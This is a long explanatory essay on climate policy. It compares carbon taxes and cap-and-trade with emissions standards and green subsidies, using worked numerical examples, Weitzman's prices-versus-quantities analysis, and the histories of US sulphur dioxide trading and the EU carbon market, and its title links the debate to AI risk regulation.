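# Carbon pricing versus regulation and green industrial policy, and what the contest suggests for AI risk

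## The instruments and how the argument began

Governments that want to cut carbon dioxide emissions can charge for each tonne, make rules about what firms may emit or build, or subsidise cleaner alternatives. Economists have mostly favoured the charge, which they call a carbon price. Governments have relied at least as much on rules and subsidies, though carbon prices now apply to just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The argument is more than forty years old, and governments have tried every option somewhere, so there is a record to examine. People concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice between taxes, permits, liability and direct rules, but have almost no record of their own.

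### Emissions as an externality

A motorist who fills a tank pays for the oil, the refining and the delivery. The price doesn't include the harm that the exhaust will do, by warming the climate, to people who had no part in the sale. Economists call this kind of unpriced cost to others an externality.

Wichman's course notes, *how would an economist solve climate change?*, use a small petrol market as an example. Sellers supply 500 gallons a year at $3.50 each, and every gallon does $2 of climate damage that neither buyers nor sellers pay for. The last gallon sold is worth about $3.50 to its buyer but costs the world $5.50, so the market sells too much. If the government charges $2 a gallon, sales fall to 400 gallons.

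That remedy, the basis of the carbon tax, goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 to tax pollution at the value of the damage it does. In a chapter of Kotchen, Stock and Wolfram (2020), *Environmental and Energy Policy and the Economy*, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins compares it with a rival view from Ronald Coase's work of 1960, that the problem is a missing property right, because nobody owns the clean air and so nobody can charge for its use. By the end of the 1960s Thomas Crocker and J. H. Dales had each turned Coase's idea into a scheme for a permit market, in which a regulator issues a limited number of permits to pollute and lets firms trade them.

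Carbon dioxide also differs from most pollutants in that it spreads worldwide. Soot harms the people downwind of the chimney, whereas greenhouse gases stay in the air long enough to mix, so their concentration is roughly the same all over the world whatever their source (US Environmental Protection Agency, *Atmospheric Lifetime and Global Warming Potential Defined*). Warming depends on the total stock in the atmosphere, so the place of origin does not matter, as Stern (2008) points out in *The Economics of Climate Change*. A tonne from a Polish power station does the same damage to the climate as a tonne from a Texan lorry. A government can therefore make its cuts wherever they are cheapest without losing any of the climate benefit.

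Burning coal releases pollutants that harm people nearby as well as carbon dioxide, so cutting a tonne of emissions near a crowded city can bring health benefits that the same cut elsewhere does not. The climate benefit of any cut is spread over the whole world, while the country that makes it bears the cost, so every country has a reason to let others go first.

### Four families of instrument

A **carbon tax** fixes a price per tonne of emissions and leaves the quantity to adjust. Sweden has had one since 1991. It began at 250 kronor (€23) a tonne and in 2026 stands at 1,520 kronor (€138) for natural gas and coal, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden's carbon tax*. The carbon dioxide from a fuel is proportional to the carbon in it, so the authorities can charge by the litre or kilogram of fuel without measuring emissions. Skatteverket's *Excise duty on fuel* lists a carbon tax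 of 3.27 kronor a litre on ordinary petrol since 1 December 2026. The revenue goes into the general budget.

The party that hands over a tax may not bear all of it. In Wichman's petrol market, the $2 charge raises the pump price by $1.50, to $5, and lowers what sellers keep by 50 cents, to $3. Of the $800 the government collects, buyers bear $600 and sellers $200. If buyers had a good substitute for petrol, sellers would bear more of the burden.

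Under **cap-and-trade**, the government fixes total emissions, issues tradable permits (usually called allowances) up to that total, and lets the price adjust. The best-known example is the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which has covered power generation and heavy industry since 2005 and later added aviation and shipping, according to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Each allowance covers one tonne, and the system covers around 40% of the EU's emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the market's review. Firms can trade allowances without changing the total. A firm that can cut a tonne for less than the price of an allowance gains by cutting and selling its spare allowance, and a firm whose cuts would cost more than that price gains by buying it.

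The cap shrinks each year. ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* puts the annual cut for 2024 to 2027 at 4.3% of the system's 2008–2012 emissions. In 2026 the European Commission proposed smaller cuts from 2031, under which new allowances would still be issued in the 2040s.

Who pays depends on how firms get their allowances. If the government auctions them, it raises money much as a tax would, and the EU system has raised more than €270 billion since 2013. If the government gives them away, firms keep that value, sometimes as windfall profit. With a price floor and ceiling, as in California, cap-and-trade behaves more like a tax. Stavins concludes that the detailed design of either instrument may matter more than the choice between them. Most of the debate over carbon pricing versus regulation and subsidies applies to both carbon taxes and cap-and-trade.

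**Standards.** A performance standard sets an allowed level of emissions, often per unit of output, and leaves the method to the firm. For example, a vehicle emissions standard limits the average emissions per kilometre of the cars a manufacturer sells, and the manufacturer can meet it with lighter bodies, better engines or electric models. A technology standard requires or bans a particular technology. Germany's phase-out of coal power is an example.

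Wichman, like many textbooks, lists regulation as making the quantity of emissions certain. That is true of a rule that caps each firm's total, but a limit on a car's emissions per kilometre leaves the total to depend on how many cars people buy and how far they drive them. Regulation and carbon pricing also overlap, since many performance standards let firms that beat the standard sell credits to firms that miss it. China's national emissions trading system works this way, and Stavins describes it as a set of tradable performance standards with no fixed cap.

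**Subsidies and green industrial policy.** With a subsidy, the government pays part of the price of a cleaner product. The US Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) of August 2022 offered a tax credit of $7,500 for buying a new electric car and $4,000 for a used one, according to the environmental news site Grist. The law sets the payment per car, but the total cost to the treasury and the effect on emissions depend on how many people claim it. People who keep driving old petrol cars pay nothing extra. Green industrial policy is a broader programme of subsidies, tax credits and public investment meant to build up clean industries at home, so its supporters judge it by new factories and falling prices as well as by current emissions.

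| Instrument | Who pays | Who sees the cost | What the government fixes | What adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Buyers and sellers of fuel | Anyone at a petrol pump or with a heating bill | Price per tonne | Total emissions |
| Cap-and-trade | Firms that must buy allowances, and their customers | Mainly the firms; households notice dearer power | Total emissions of the covered sectors | Price per tonne |
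| Performance standard | Regulated firms, then their customers | Mainly the firms; for buyers it is part of the product's price | Emissions allowed, often per unit of output | Method, cost and, under a per-unit limit, total emissions |
| Technology standard | The same, and owners of banned equipment | Firms, and anyone who wanted what the law bans | The technology | Cost, and how much people use it |
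| Subsidy | Taxpayers | Few people, since it is one item in a large budget | Payment per car, panel or factory | Take-up, public spending and total emissions |

The considerations in the third column have had a large influence on policy. According to the political theory that Stavins reviews, legislators favour instruments with visible benefits and hidden costs. Industry has reason to dislike a simple pollution tax because a firm pays to reduce its emissions and pays again for every tonne it still emits. Under a standard, the firm pays only to comply, and free allowances may even leave it better off. Environmental groups long preferred cap-and-trade to a tax, partly because it made the benefits obvious while obscuring the costs.

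### From cap-and-trade to subsidies in the United States

The case for taxing carbon took shape in 1981, when the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared the available remedies and judged a tax the most powerful. The first serious American attempt at something similar was President Clinton's "BTU tax" of 1993, a charge on the heat content of fuels, which failed before the Senate voted on it. Cap-and-trade meanwhile gained a good reputation from a market in sulphur dioxide permits, which the first President Bush had championed to reduce acid rain. That market halved the emissions it covered at a lower cost than conventional rules would have imposed, and the EU used it as a model for its own carbon market.

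So when Democrats next tried, in 2009, they chose permits. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey sponsored the American Clean Energy and Security Act. Physics Today's *Divisions heat up as Senate mulls carbon caps* described it as a bill of more than 1,400 pages with a national cap-and-trade system as its centrepiece. Shell, Ford and General Electric supported it, as did the mineworkers' and car workers' unions. The House passed it on 26 June by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. According to Talking Points Memo's *House climate bill passes barely*, at least one Democrat who had voted yes was allowed to switch to no once the bill had enough votes to pass. The Senate never voted on it. Listgarten (2022), in *One of the biggest failures in 50 years of energy policy*, recounts that on 22 July 2010 the majority leader, Harry Reid, declined to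 bring the bill up because it lacked the votes, despite a 59-seat Democratic majority.

Explanations of the bill's failure differ and suggest different lessons. In E&E News' *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* (2016), Markey blamed the work that went into President Obama's health care law. If he is right, the same bill might have passed in a quieter year. Stavins points to Republican conservatives and coal-state Democrats, who succeeded in renaming the scheme "cap-and-tax", so that cap-and-trade lost its old advantage of hiding the price. Grist also blames the fossil fuel lobby, citing a 2019 study which found that lobbying cut the bill's chances by 13%. The House vote is some evidence against Markey's account. Support was already thin in June 2009, before the health care fight peaked, and a member who asks to change a yes to a no plainly sees the yes as a liability.

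Over the next decade the Democrats themselves lost interest in a carbon price. Senator Bernie Sanders ran on a carbon tax in 2016 but later dropped it. The Green New Deal, which the party's left wing backed with the youth-led Sunrise Movement, did not include one. Part of the reason was fairness. A fuel tax takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones unless the government returns the money, and politicians have found it hard to win support by promising to return it.

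Technology had changed too. By 2022 solar power cost less than a fifth of its 2009 price, and wind turbines less than half. The Harvard economist James Stock told Grist that in the mid-2000s there had been no good way to reduce emissions "other than using less". A carbon price is well suited to making people use less. Once there were clean alternatives, Congress could pay people to buy them. The IRA did this, and its only charge on polluters was a fee on excess methane. It lasted in full for less than three years. In July 2025 a new Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), which ended or shortened most of the IRA's clean energy credits.

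### Two yardsticks and three positions

That history is awkward for supporters of both instruments, because the one economists recommended never became national law and the one that did soon lost much of its content. Comparing the two requires two separate measures.

One measure is cost per tonne cut, meaning what society gives up to avoid a tonne of emissions. This excludes money that only changes hands, such as the $800 of tax in Wichman's petrol market, which the government can still spend or return. The loss comes from the 100 gallons that people no longer buy. Those gallons were worth more to them than they cost to produce, by $100 in total if supply and demand follow straight lines. The avoided damage, by comparison, is worth $200. Subsidies require the same distinction, because their cost to the treasury can differ greatly from their cost to society.

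The other yardstick is the chance that a legislature enacts the instrument and that later ones keep it. Stavins suggests combining the two by weighting each instrument's net benefits by the probability that a government implements it within some period. Suppose a carbon tax would bring $100 billion of net benefits but has a 10% chance of passing, while a subsidy would bring $30 billion and has a 50% chance. The tax's expected net benefits are then $10 billion and the subsidy's are $15 billion. This calculation is crude because the probabilities are guesses, a law that passes may not survive, and enacting one instrument can change the odds for another. But it avoids comparing an ideal tax with a real subsidy, which Stavins warns against.

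Two yardsticks do not cover everything. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lists six criteria in the policy chapter of its sixth assessment. One is fairness, and much of its effect is on whether a policy can pass. Another, "transformative potential", is harder to capture with the two yardsticks, because a subsidy that looks expensive per tonne of emissions cut today may make every later tonne cheaper to cut.

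Advocates of a carbon price argue that it must be central to policy if deep emissions cuts are to be affordable, because emissions come from too many sources for regulators to write a sensible rule for each. Advocates of standards reply that price hardly affects many decisions, and that voters will accept a rule they would refuse as a tax. The IPCC finds that regulation often has more political support than pricing but tends to cost more. Advocates of green industrial policy want to make clean technology cheap before making dirty technology expensive. David Hart of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shares this view but still expects a carbon tax to be crucial in some places for the final emissions cuts. Stavins, who favours carbon pricing, accepts that a price alone is not sufficient.

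Few of them want only one instrument. They disagree about which should do the most to cut emissions and which should come first, and much of that disagreement depends on facts: how far each instrument has cut emissions, how much each tonne cost, which laws passed and which of those survived. The hardest of these questions to settle is whether subsidies and standards make a carbon price easier to adopt, by creating industries and voters with a stake in it, or let governments put it off indefinitely.

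## The economists' case for a carbon price

Economists who put a carbon price first argue mainly that it cuts emissions at a lower cost than other policies. Emissions come from millions of sources. Some can cut cheaply and others can't, and officials rarely know which. A single price leads the cheap sources to cut more and the expensive ones to cut less, without officials having to identify them. Economists developed this argument over about half a century, and those who contributed to it did not all agree.

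### From factory smoke to pollution permits

One of Pigou's examples in *The Economics of Welfare* was factory smoke. People in smoky towns spent more on washing clothes, cleaning rooms and artificial light, and the factory paid for none of it. Alongside his tax, Pigou proposed bounties for activities that help bystanders, but he did not expect taxes and bounties to be enough in every case. In towns, where each building affects many others, he wanted an authority to directly control what people built.

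Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) objected to the conclusion most economists had drawn from Pigou, that a factory's owner should be liable for the damage its smoke causes. Stopping the smoke also harms the factory and its customers. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) illustrates this with a paper mill on a river that a town uses for fishing and kayaking. Polluting the river harms the town, but keeping it clean harms the mill, and for Coase "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm".

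If the two sides can bargain cheaply, they will reach that outcome themselves. Brookings' *Pricing Pollution* explains that this works whichever side holds the right to the river. If the mill has a right to pollute, it will accept payment to stop when stopping costs it less than the pollution costs the town, and if the town has a right to clean water, it will sell some of that right when the mill's gain exceeds its own loss. Who pays depends on who holds the right. But bargaining works only when there are few parties, and climate change involves everybody, so a government has to create the price.

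Pigou's tax also had a practical difficulty. It should equal the damage from one more tonne at the ideal level of pollution, but nobody has observed the damage at that level. *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020) describes how economists gave up on the ideal around 1970. Dales, writing about the Great Lakes, held that economists could say little about how clean the water should be but a great deal about how to get it that clean. William Baumol and Wallace Oates independently reached the same view, but preferred a tax to permits. Politicians would choose the target, and a price would achieve it cheaply. Oates later recalled having wrongly believed that Dales's permits were politically hopeless.

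This retreat made the case for a carbon price much easier to defend. Showing that a tax produces the right amount of pollution requires an estimate of the damage, but people who distrust every estimate of climate damage can still accept that a uniform price meets a chosen target at the lowest cost.

### Why equal marginal costs give the lowest total

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes and the government wants to cut their combined emissions by 80 tonnes. Each plant's marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne, rises as it uses up its easy options. After a plant has cut q tonnes, the next one costs q dollars at plant A and 3q dollars at plant B. The total cost of cutting q tonnes is the area under the plant's marginal cost line, which is q²/2 for A and 3q²/2 for B.

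A rule requiring each plant to cut 40 tonnes costs A $800 and B $2,400, for a total of $3,200. A could cut another tonne for about $40, while B's last tonne costs about $120, so moving one tonne of cuts from B to A saves about $80. Each further tonne moved saves less, until both plants' marginal costs are $60 and moving more would save nothing. A then cuts 60 tonnes for $1,800 and B cuts 20 for $600. The total is $2,400, a quarter less for the same 80 tonnes.

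A price of $60 a tonne produces that split without anyone telling either plant how much to cut. Plant A keeps cutting as long as the next tonne costs less than $60, so it stops at 60 tonnes. Plant B does the same and stops at 20.

The general proof is short. Let Cᵢ(qᵢ) be firm i's cost of cutting qᵢ tonnes, and let Q be the total cut that the government wants. The cheapest way to divide Q satisfies

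Cᵢ′(qᵢ) = λ for every firm,

where Cᵢ′ is the firm's marginal cost and λ is one number common to all of them. If two firms had different marginal costs, shifting a tonne between them would save money. A firm that faces a tax t cuts until Cᵢ′(qᵢ) = t. Setting t equal to λ therefore gives the cheapest division. Baumol and Oates published the first formal proof for a tax in 1971.

Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972) extended the result to permits. He started from Kenneth Arrow's finding that competition cannot work if every pairing of polluter and victim needs its own market, because each market then has only one buyer and one seller. Berta explains that Montgomery avoided this problem by noting that victims usually don't care whose pollution reaches them, so one market can serve many polluters. Montgomery proved that a competitive permit market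 meets its target at the lowest cost to the firms in it.

The table compares the rule with a tax and with a cap of 120 tonnes under which the government gives each plant 60 free permits.

| Policy | A cuts | B cuts | Cost of the cuts | A pays in all | B pays in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts by rule | 40 | 40 | $3,200 | $800 | $2,400 |
| Tax of $60 a tonne | 60 | 20 | $2,400 | $4,200 | $5,400 |
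| Free permits, 60 each | 60 | 20 | $2,400 | $600 | $1,800 |

The tax saves society $800 compared with the rule, but it triples what the plants pay, because they owe the government $7,200 for the 120 tonnes they still emit. With free permits instead, plant A sells 20 to plant B for $1,200, and both end up better off than under the rule.

The government could give all 120 permits to A. B would then buy 80 of them for $4,800, but A would still cut 60 and B would still cut 20. Legislators can therefore use permits to win over particular industries without raising the total cost or total emissions. Stavins, in Kotchen and colleagues, calls this the primary reason that democracies have adopted cap-and-trade. A carbon tax attracts the same lobbying, but legislators tend to respond with exemptions, which can raise both the total cost and total emissions.

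### What a regulator would have to know

A regulator could in principle order A to cut 60 tonnes and B to cut 20, but to choose those numbers it would have to know how fast each plant's marginal cost rises. If it mixed the two plants up and ordered A to cut 20 and B to cut 60, the total cost would be $5,600, far more than with equal cuts. The plants' operators know their own costs, but each has a reason to overstate them so that the other has to make the larger cut. A real regulator faces thousands of plants, and their costs change whenever the price of gas does.

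A tax requires less information, because the government needs to know only how much all the plants together will cut at a given price. It can find this out by raising the tax if cuts fall short. Dales disliked this trial and error, which a cap avoids.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman warned against overstating the informational advantage of prices, because choosing the right price takes exactly the same knowledge of costs and benefits as choosing the right total quantity. A price does have an advantage in dividing that total among many producers, and Weitzman accepted that it automatically screens out those with high costs.

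### Consumption, invention and revenue

A rule about how plants operate leaves out one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions, which is to produce less. Brookings makes this point about limits on emissions per unit of output. A power station that meets a standard of half a tonne per megawatt-hour pays nothing for that half tonne, so neither do its customers. A carbon price of $60 per tonne would raise the price of each megawatt-hour by up to $30, and some customers would use less electricity. A technology standard also leaves out this option, and it rules out cheaper methods that the regulator didn't think of.

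A price also keeps rewarding cuts after a plant has met the target. Suppose an invention lowers plant B's marginal cost from 3q to 2q. If a rule requires B to cut 20 tonnes, the invention saves B $200. Under a $60 tax it saves $300, because B now cuts 30 tonnes and avoids tax on the extra ten. The gap widens with better inventions. A cap gives a similar reward to the first plant that adopts the invention, but if every plant adopts it, the permit price falls and total emissions don't change. According to Stavins, theorists have found either that taxes and auctioned permits give equal incentives to innovate or that neither is better in general.

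A carbon price also raises revenue, and how the government uses it can change the policy's cost considerably. Taxes on wages and profits discourage work and investment, so using carbon revenue to cut them offsets part of the cost of the carbon price. Stavins reports estimates by Lawrence Goulder and Marc Hafstead that the net cost is 15% lower if the revenue pays for cuts in payroll taxes than if it goes back to households in equal rebates. It is 26% lower with cuts in personal income tax and 67% lower with cuts in corporate tax. A government that gives permits away forgoes this revenue. The advantage of equal rebates is that the same sum means more to a poor household than to a rich one.

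In January 2019 economists turned these arguments into a policy proposal, the Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*. Its original signatories included 28 Nobel laureates, four former heads of the Federal Reserve and fifteen former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. They called a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions at the necessary scale and speed. They proposed raising the tax every year until the United States met its emissions goals and returning all the revenue to citizens in equal payments. They also proposed a border charge to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price, and argued that a high enough tax would replace various "less efficient" regulations.

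Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, judged three and a half of the five points to be basic economics. By the estimates above, equal payments are an expensive way to use the revenue. The signatories chose them for fairness and in the hope of appealing to voters, who have often disliked carbon taxes. The promise to replace regulations also goes further than the least-cost theorem justifies, because the theorem depends on several assumptions.

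### What the theorem assumes

The economists' case for a carbon price holds only if firms and households know their options and choose the cheapest, and no firm is large enough to move the permit price. Most importantly, unpriced emissions must be the only thing wrong with the market.

Rented housing does not meet that last condition. A landlord who pays for insulation gets little of the saving if the tenant pays the heating bill, and a higher fuel price does not fix this. Research does not meet it either, because other firms can copy an invention, so the inventor gets only part of its value. Pigou had already listed scientific research as an example of a service for which nobody pays in full. Stavins accepts that both problems justify other policies alongside a carbon price.

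Stiglitz (2019) goes further, arguing that actual economies depart from the simple model in several ways at once, so a step that seems to bring them closer to the ideal can make people worse off. This is a sound reason not to treat the theorem as proof, but it applies to every policy instrument and doesn't establish how large the departures are. The two-plant example is a fair guide where they are small, as between two power companies that watch their fuel bills closely.

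Some emissions are also hard to charge for. Fossil fuels are the easy case, because their carbon can be taxed at the mine, well or refinery. According to Stavins, a charge there could cover up to 98% of US carbon dioxide emissions through a few thousand firms, instead of hundreds of millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes. Farming and deforestation are harder to tax. Weisbach (2009), in *Instrument Choice Is Instrument Design*, put them at 14% and 12% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Farm emissions come from scattered sources, many of them hard to observe. A tax on deforestation would need a baseline for measuring forest loss, and the effect of felling depends on the location, the use of the timber and what replaces the trees. Weitzman gave the older example of open-pit mines, where nobody can measure how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether the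 mine has installed the required equipment.

### Tax or cap: Weitzman's rule

If the government knew every cost and benefit, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In the two-plant example, a $60 tax cuts emissions by 80 tonnes, and a cap requiring an 80-tonne cut leads to a $60 permit price. Weitzman asked what happens when the government guesses the costs wrong and cannot correct its choice for some time.

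Suppose the cost of cutting each further tonne rises in a straight line with slope c, and the benefit falls in a straight line at rate b. The government sets either instrument where it expects the two lines to cross. Each tonne then turns out to cost u dollars more to cut than the government expected, and only the firms know this.

- Under the cap, firms cut as much as before.
- Under the tax, they cut u/c tonnes less, which brings their marginal cost back down to the tax.
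- The best response would be to cut u/(b + c) tonnes less, where the new cost line crosses the benefit line.

The cap therefore adjusts too little and the tax too much. A mistake of x tonnes costs society a triangle with area (b + c)x²/2. Working out the triangle for each instrument, and subtracting the tax's loss from the cap's, leaves u²(c − b)/2c². Averaged over all the errors the government might make, this becomes

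Δ = σ²(c − b)/2c²,

where σ² is the variance of u. When Δ is positive, the tax does better. Since σ² and c² are never negative, the sign depends only on c − b. A price beats a quantity when marginal costs are steeper than marginal benefits.

For the two plants together, c is 0.75, because each extra dollar on the price brings another one and a third tonnes of cuts. Suppose every tonne costs $15 more to cut than the government expected. The $60 tax now leads to 60 tonnes of cuts, while the cap still forces 80 and the permit price rises to $75. If each tonne does $60 of damage regardless of the total, the best amount to cut is 60 tonnes, and the cap loses $150. If instead the benefit of a further tonne falls by $3 with each tonne cut, the best amount is 76 tonnes, and the cap loses $30 while the tax loses $480.

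Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula because firms respond only to their own costs, so a wrong estimate of the damage hurts a tax and a cap equally. The exception is when the costs and benefits of cutting emissions tend to be high together. A tax then leads firms to cut less when cuts are worth most, which favours a cap.

Weitzman had no general preference for prices. He pointed out that they can fail disastrously when marginal costs are nearly flat, because a small error in the price then causes a huge change in quantity. They also fail when damage jumps at a threshold, a possibility that also matters for AI. His example was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would be efficient in the textbook sense, but too few planes might turn up.

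### The argument from a stock pollutant

The damage depends on the total stock of carbon dioxide in the air, which one year's emissions hardly change. Weisbach gave the concentration in 2009 as 380 parts per million, rising by about 2 a year. On those figures, if the world emitted a tenth less than planned for a year, the concentration would be lower by about 0.2 parts per million, or one part in 1,900. The last tonne of that cut would avoid almost the same damage as the first, so b is close to zero. The cost of cutting each extra tonne in any one year rises much faster, because people take years to replace power stations and cars. Weitzman's rule therefore favours a tax, and for about fifteen years most economists who studied the question accepted that conclusion.

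Larry Karp and Christian Traeger challenged the case for a tax over a cap in 2018, in work that Stavins describes. If engineers find a cheaper way to make clean power, cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs less both now and in future. Later governments will then cut more, leaving less carbon dioxide in the air for decades. A tonne emitted today adds to that smaller stock and does less damage than expected. The cost and benefit of cutting it fall together, which is the exception that favours a cap. In Karp and Traeger's numerical climate model, the cap did better in many cases. Whether a tax or a cap is better therefore depends on the size of these effects, which depends on how future governments react to cheap technology.

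A possible tipping point, such as the loss of an ice sheet, is at most a weak additional reason to prefer a cap to a tax. Damage would jump suddenly at the tipping point, but reaching it would depend on emissions over many decades, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. One year of excess emissions matters little if the government can raise the tax afterwards.

Weisbach's more fundamental objection rests on that condition. Weitzman assumed a flat tax and a fixed cap, neither of which the government could change when it learned more. Within one country, a legislature can adjust either one, or pass a law that ties the tax rate to total emissions. With enough flexibility, the two instruments become the same again. Weisbach still slightly preferred taxes for an international system, because countries find it hard to renegotiate and cheating does more harm in a permit market. His economic argument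 is strong, but it depends on a legislature that revises the rate when there is good reason to and leaves it alone otherwise.

Firms, like governments, make errors. In *The Cost-Effectiveness Implications of Carbon Price Certainty*, Aldy and Armitage (2020) considered firms that must build equipment before they know what permits will cost. Suppose two identical plants each face a marginal cost of $q for cutting the qth tonne, and the permit price will turn out to be $60. If both foresee that price, each cuts 60 tonnes and the total cost is $3,600. If one expects $80 and the other $40, they cut 80 and 40 tonnes. The total cut is the same, but it costs $4,000. A tax announced in advance avoids this error.

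In Aldy and Armitage's simulations, uncertain permit prices raised the cost of abatement by a median of 21%. They based the uncertainty on the EU market between 2008 and 2018, an unusually troubled decade, so uncertainty in a steadier market would probably raise costs less. But evidence from California suggests the problem is real. In the state's market for low-carbon fuel credits, on days with several trades, the highest price exceeded the lowest by more than 20% on average, so firms paying these different prices were not equalising their marginal costs.

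Permits that firms can save for later or borrow from future years narrow the difference between a cap and a tax. A firm can emit more in years when cutting emissions is expensive and less when it is cheap, while the total over several years stays the same, as Brookings describes. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports letting firms save permits when regulating stock pollutants. But in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman found that in a model where firms learn about future costs well before regulators do, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beat a system with saving and borrowing.

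### Price floors and ceilings

A government can also combine the two instruments by setting a cap, refusing to sell permits below a minimum price, and offering extra permits at a maximum price. Suppose the two plants face the same cap as before, with a floor of $50 and a ceiling of $70. If costs turn out $15 higher than expected, the permit price rises to $70 instead of the $75 it would reach under the cap alone, and the plants cut about 73 tonnes instead of 80. If costs turn out $15 lower, the price falls to $50 instead of $45, and the plants cut about 87 tonnes.

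Southern California's market for nitrogen oxide permits shows why a price ceiling can matter. During the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, the permit price rose a hundredfold, according to Aldy and Armitage.

Environmental groups dislike price ceilings on permits because a ceiling gives up the certainty about emissions that made a cap attractive. The government can meet part of that objection by taking the extra permits it sells at the ceiling from a reserve set aside within the cap, or from future years' permits. The timing of emissions hardly matters for a pollutant like carbon dioxide, which does its damage by accumulating. Legislators can also make a tax more like a cap by adding a rule that raises the rate if emissions exceed a target. Stavins therefore describes a continuum, with a pure tax at one end and a pure cap at the other.

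### Sulphur dioxide trading in the United States

The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990, is the standard evidence that the theory works in practice. A power company could fit scrubbers to its chimneys, switch to coal with less sulphur, or buy permits from a company that had cut its emissions by more than it needed to. Many switched, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap to ship east. A rule requiring scrubbers at every plant would have prevented that saving.

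Stavins cites an estimate that trading cut the cost of abatement by more than half compared with a well-designed conventional rule. That rule never existed, so the estimate depends on a model of what it would have cost. There is more direct evidence that companies found trading partners easily and spent little on making deals.

Another weakness of the programme was that companies could trade sulphur dioxide permits one for one across the country, even though the harm depends on who lives downwind. Brookings compares a factory upwind of Cleveland with one in the Nevada desert, where the same pollution does much less harm. A trade that moves emissions towards a crowded city can lower costs and still increase the damage. Carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so although sulphur dioxide made the theory famous, the theory fits carbon dioxide better.

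The price was also unstable. Aldy and Armitage found that sulphur dioxide permit prices fluctuated more than the prices of oil, natural gas or American shares over comparable periods. By 2010 new federal rules with limits for individual states had made the national permits almost worthless, including those that companies had saved for later, though the emissions cuts lasted.

### The EU price collapse and its repair

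The price in the EU's carbon market collapsed twice, for different reasons. In the pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave firms more allowances than they turned out to need. The price more than halved within weeks in the spring of 2006, when the first verified emissions figures revealed the surplus. It then sank almost to zero, because firms couldn't carry pilot-phase allowances over into the next phase.

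The later collapse lasted longer. The price fell from nearly €30 in mid-2008 to below €5 in 2013. By then, firms held about two billion surplus allowances, roughly a year's worth of emissions. Stavins attributes the collapse to a cap that wasn't very ambitious, the recession of 2008 and 2009, and other climate policies that covered the same emissions.

Suppose the government keeps its cap, which requires 80 tonnes of cuts, and adds another policy, a rule that plant B must cut 30 tonnes instead of 20. Plant A then has to cut only 50 tonnes, so the permit price falls to $50. Total emissions don't change, but the total cost of the cuts rises from $2,400 to $2,600. Under a $60 tax, the same rule would increase total cuts to 90 tonnes, but a $67.50 tax would achieve that at lower cost. European governments were subsidising wind and solar power under a fixed cap, so when that power displaced a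 coal plant, other emitters could use the plant's allowances.

Whether the low price was a failure depends on its cause. Stavins considers it an advantage that the price falls in a recession, because this eases the burden on industry when output is already down, and the EU's emissions stayed within the cap. But a price of €5 gives a firm almost no reason to build a low-carbon plant that will last forty years. A firm might have invested anyway if it expected the cap to tighten and the price to recover, though the surplus was so large that it had little reason to expect this.

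The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances that it had planned to sell between 2014 and 2016. In January 2019 it opened the market stability reserve, which adjusts the supply automatically. During the reserve's first five years, if firms held more than 833 million surplus allowances, the EU withheld 24% of the surplus from the coming year's auctions. If they held fewer than 400 million, it released 100 million. A reform agreed in 2018 allowed the EU to cancel much of what the reserve held from 2023 onwards.

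The price passed €25 in 2019 and briefly reached €100 in early 2023. The reserve doesn't account for the whole rise, since the EU also tightened its 2030 target and gas prices soared. But the price began to climb in 2018, after the reform and before the reserve had taken in any allowances, which suggests that traders were responding to the scarcity they expected.

Unlike a price floor, the reserve responds to the number of spare allowances and does not guarantee a price, so investors still have to forecast one. The reserve also means that the cap no longer fixes total emissions. When a government closes a coal plant, some of the allowances the plant would have used can now end up in the reserve, and if the EU cancels them, total emissions fall.

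## The case for standards and direct regulation

Advocates of regulation doubt that people's decisions are as separate as the economists' argument assumes. That argument treats emissions as the sum of millions of individual decisions, each of which a price can shift a little. But whether a commuter can do without a petrol car depends on where the chargers and railway stations are and how far the city has spread, and no commuter can change those things when fuel prices rise.

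### Climate change as a problem of whole systems

Rosenbloom, Markard and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why carbon pricing is not sufficient to mitigate climate change* that transport, heating and food each depend on a system of technologies, infrastructure, regulations, businesses and habits that developed around fossil fuels over decades. The parts of each system reinforce one another, a condition known as lock-in. For example, cities spread out because people had cars, and residents now need cars to cover the longer distances. A carbon price corrects one price but leaves most of the system unchanged.

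They also object that a carbon price leads firms to make the cheapest cuts first, when, in a phrase they borrow from Patt and Lilliestam, "we must eventually pick all of the apples on the tree". A cheap partial cut can even get in the way of a full one. Suppose a coal plant emits 100 tonnes a year. Converting it to gas costs $1,000 a year and cuts 50 tonnes, while replacing it with wind power costs $4,000 a year and cuts all 100. Under a $40 carbon tax, gas saves the owner $2,000 in tax, for a gain of $1,000. Wind saves $4,000 in tax, which only covers its cost. The owner chooses gas, and the country later has to close the plant early, probably with compensation. Rosenbloom and colleagues note that companies still invest in long-lived gas infrastructure in places with prominent carbon prices.

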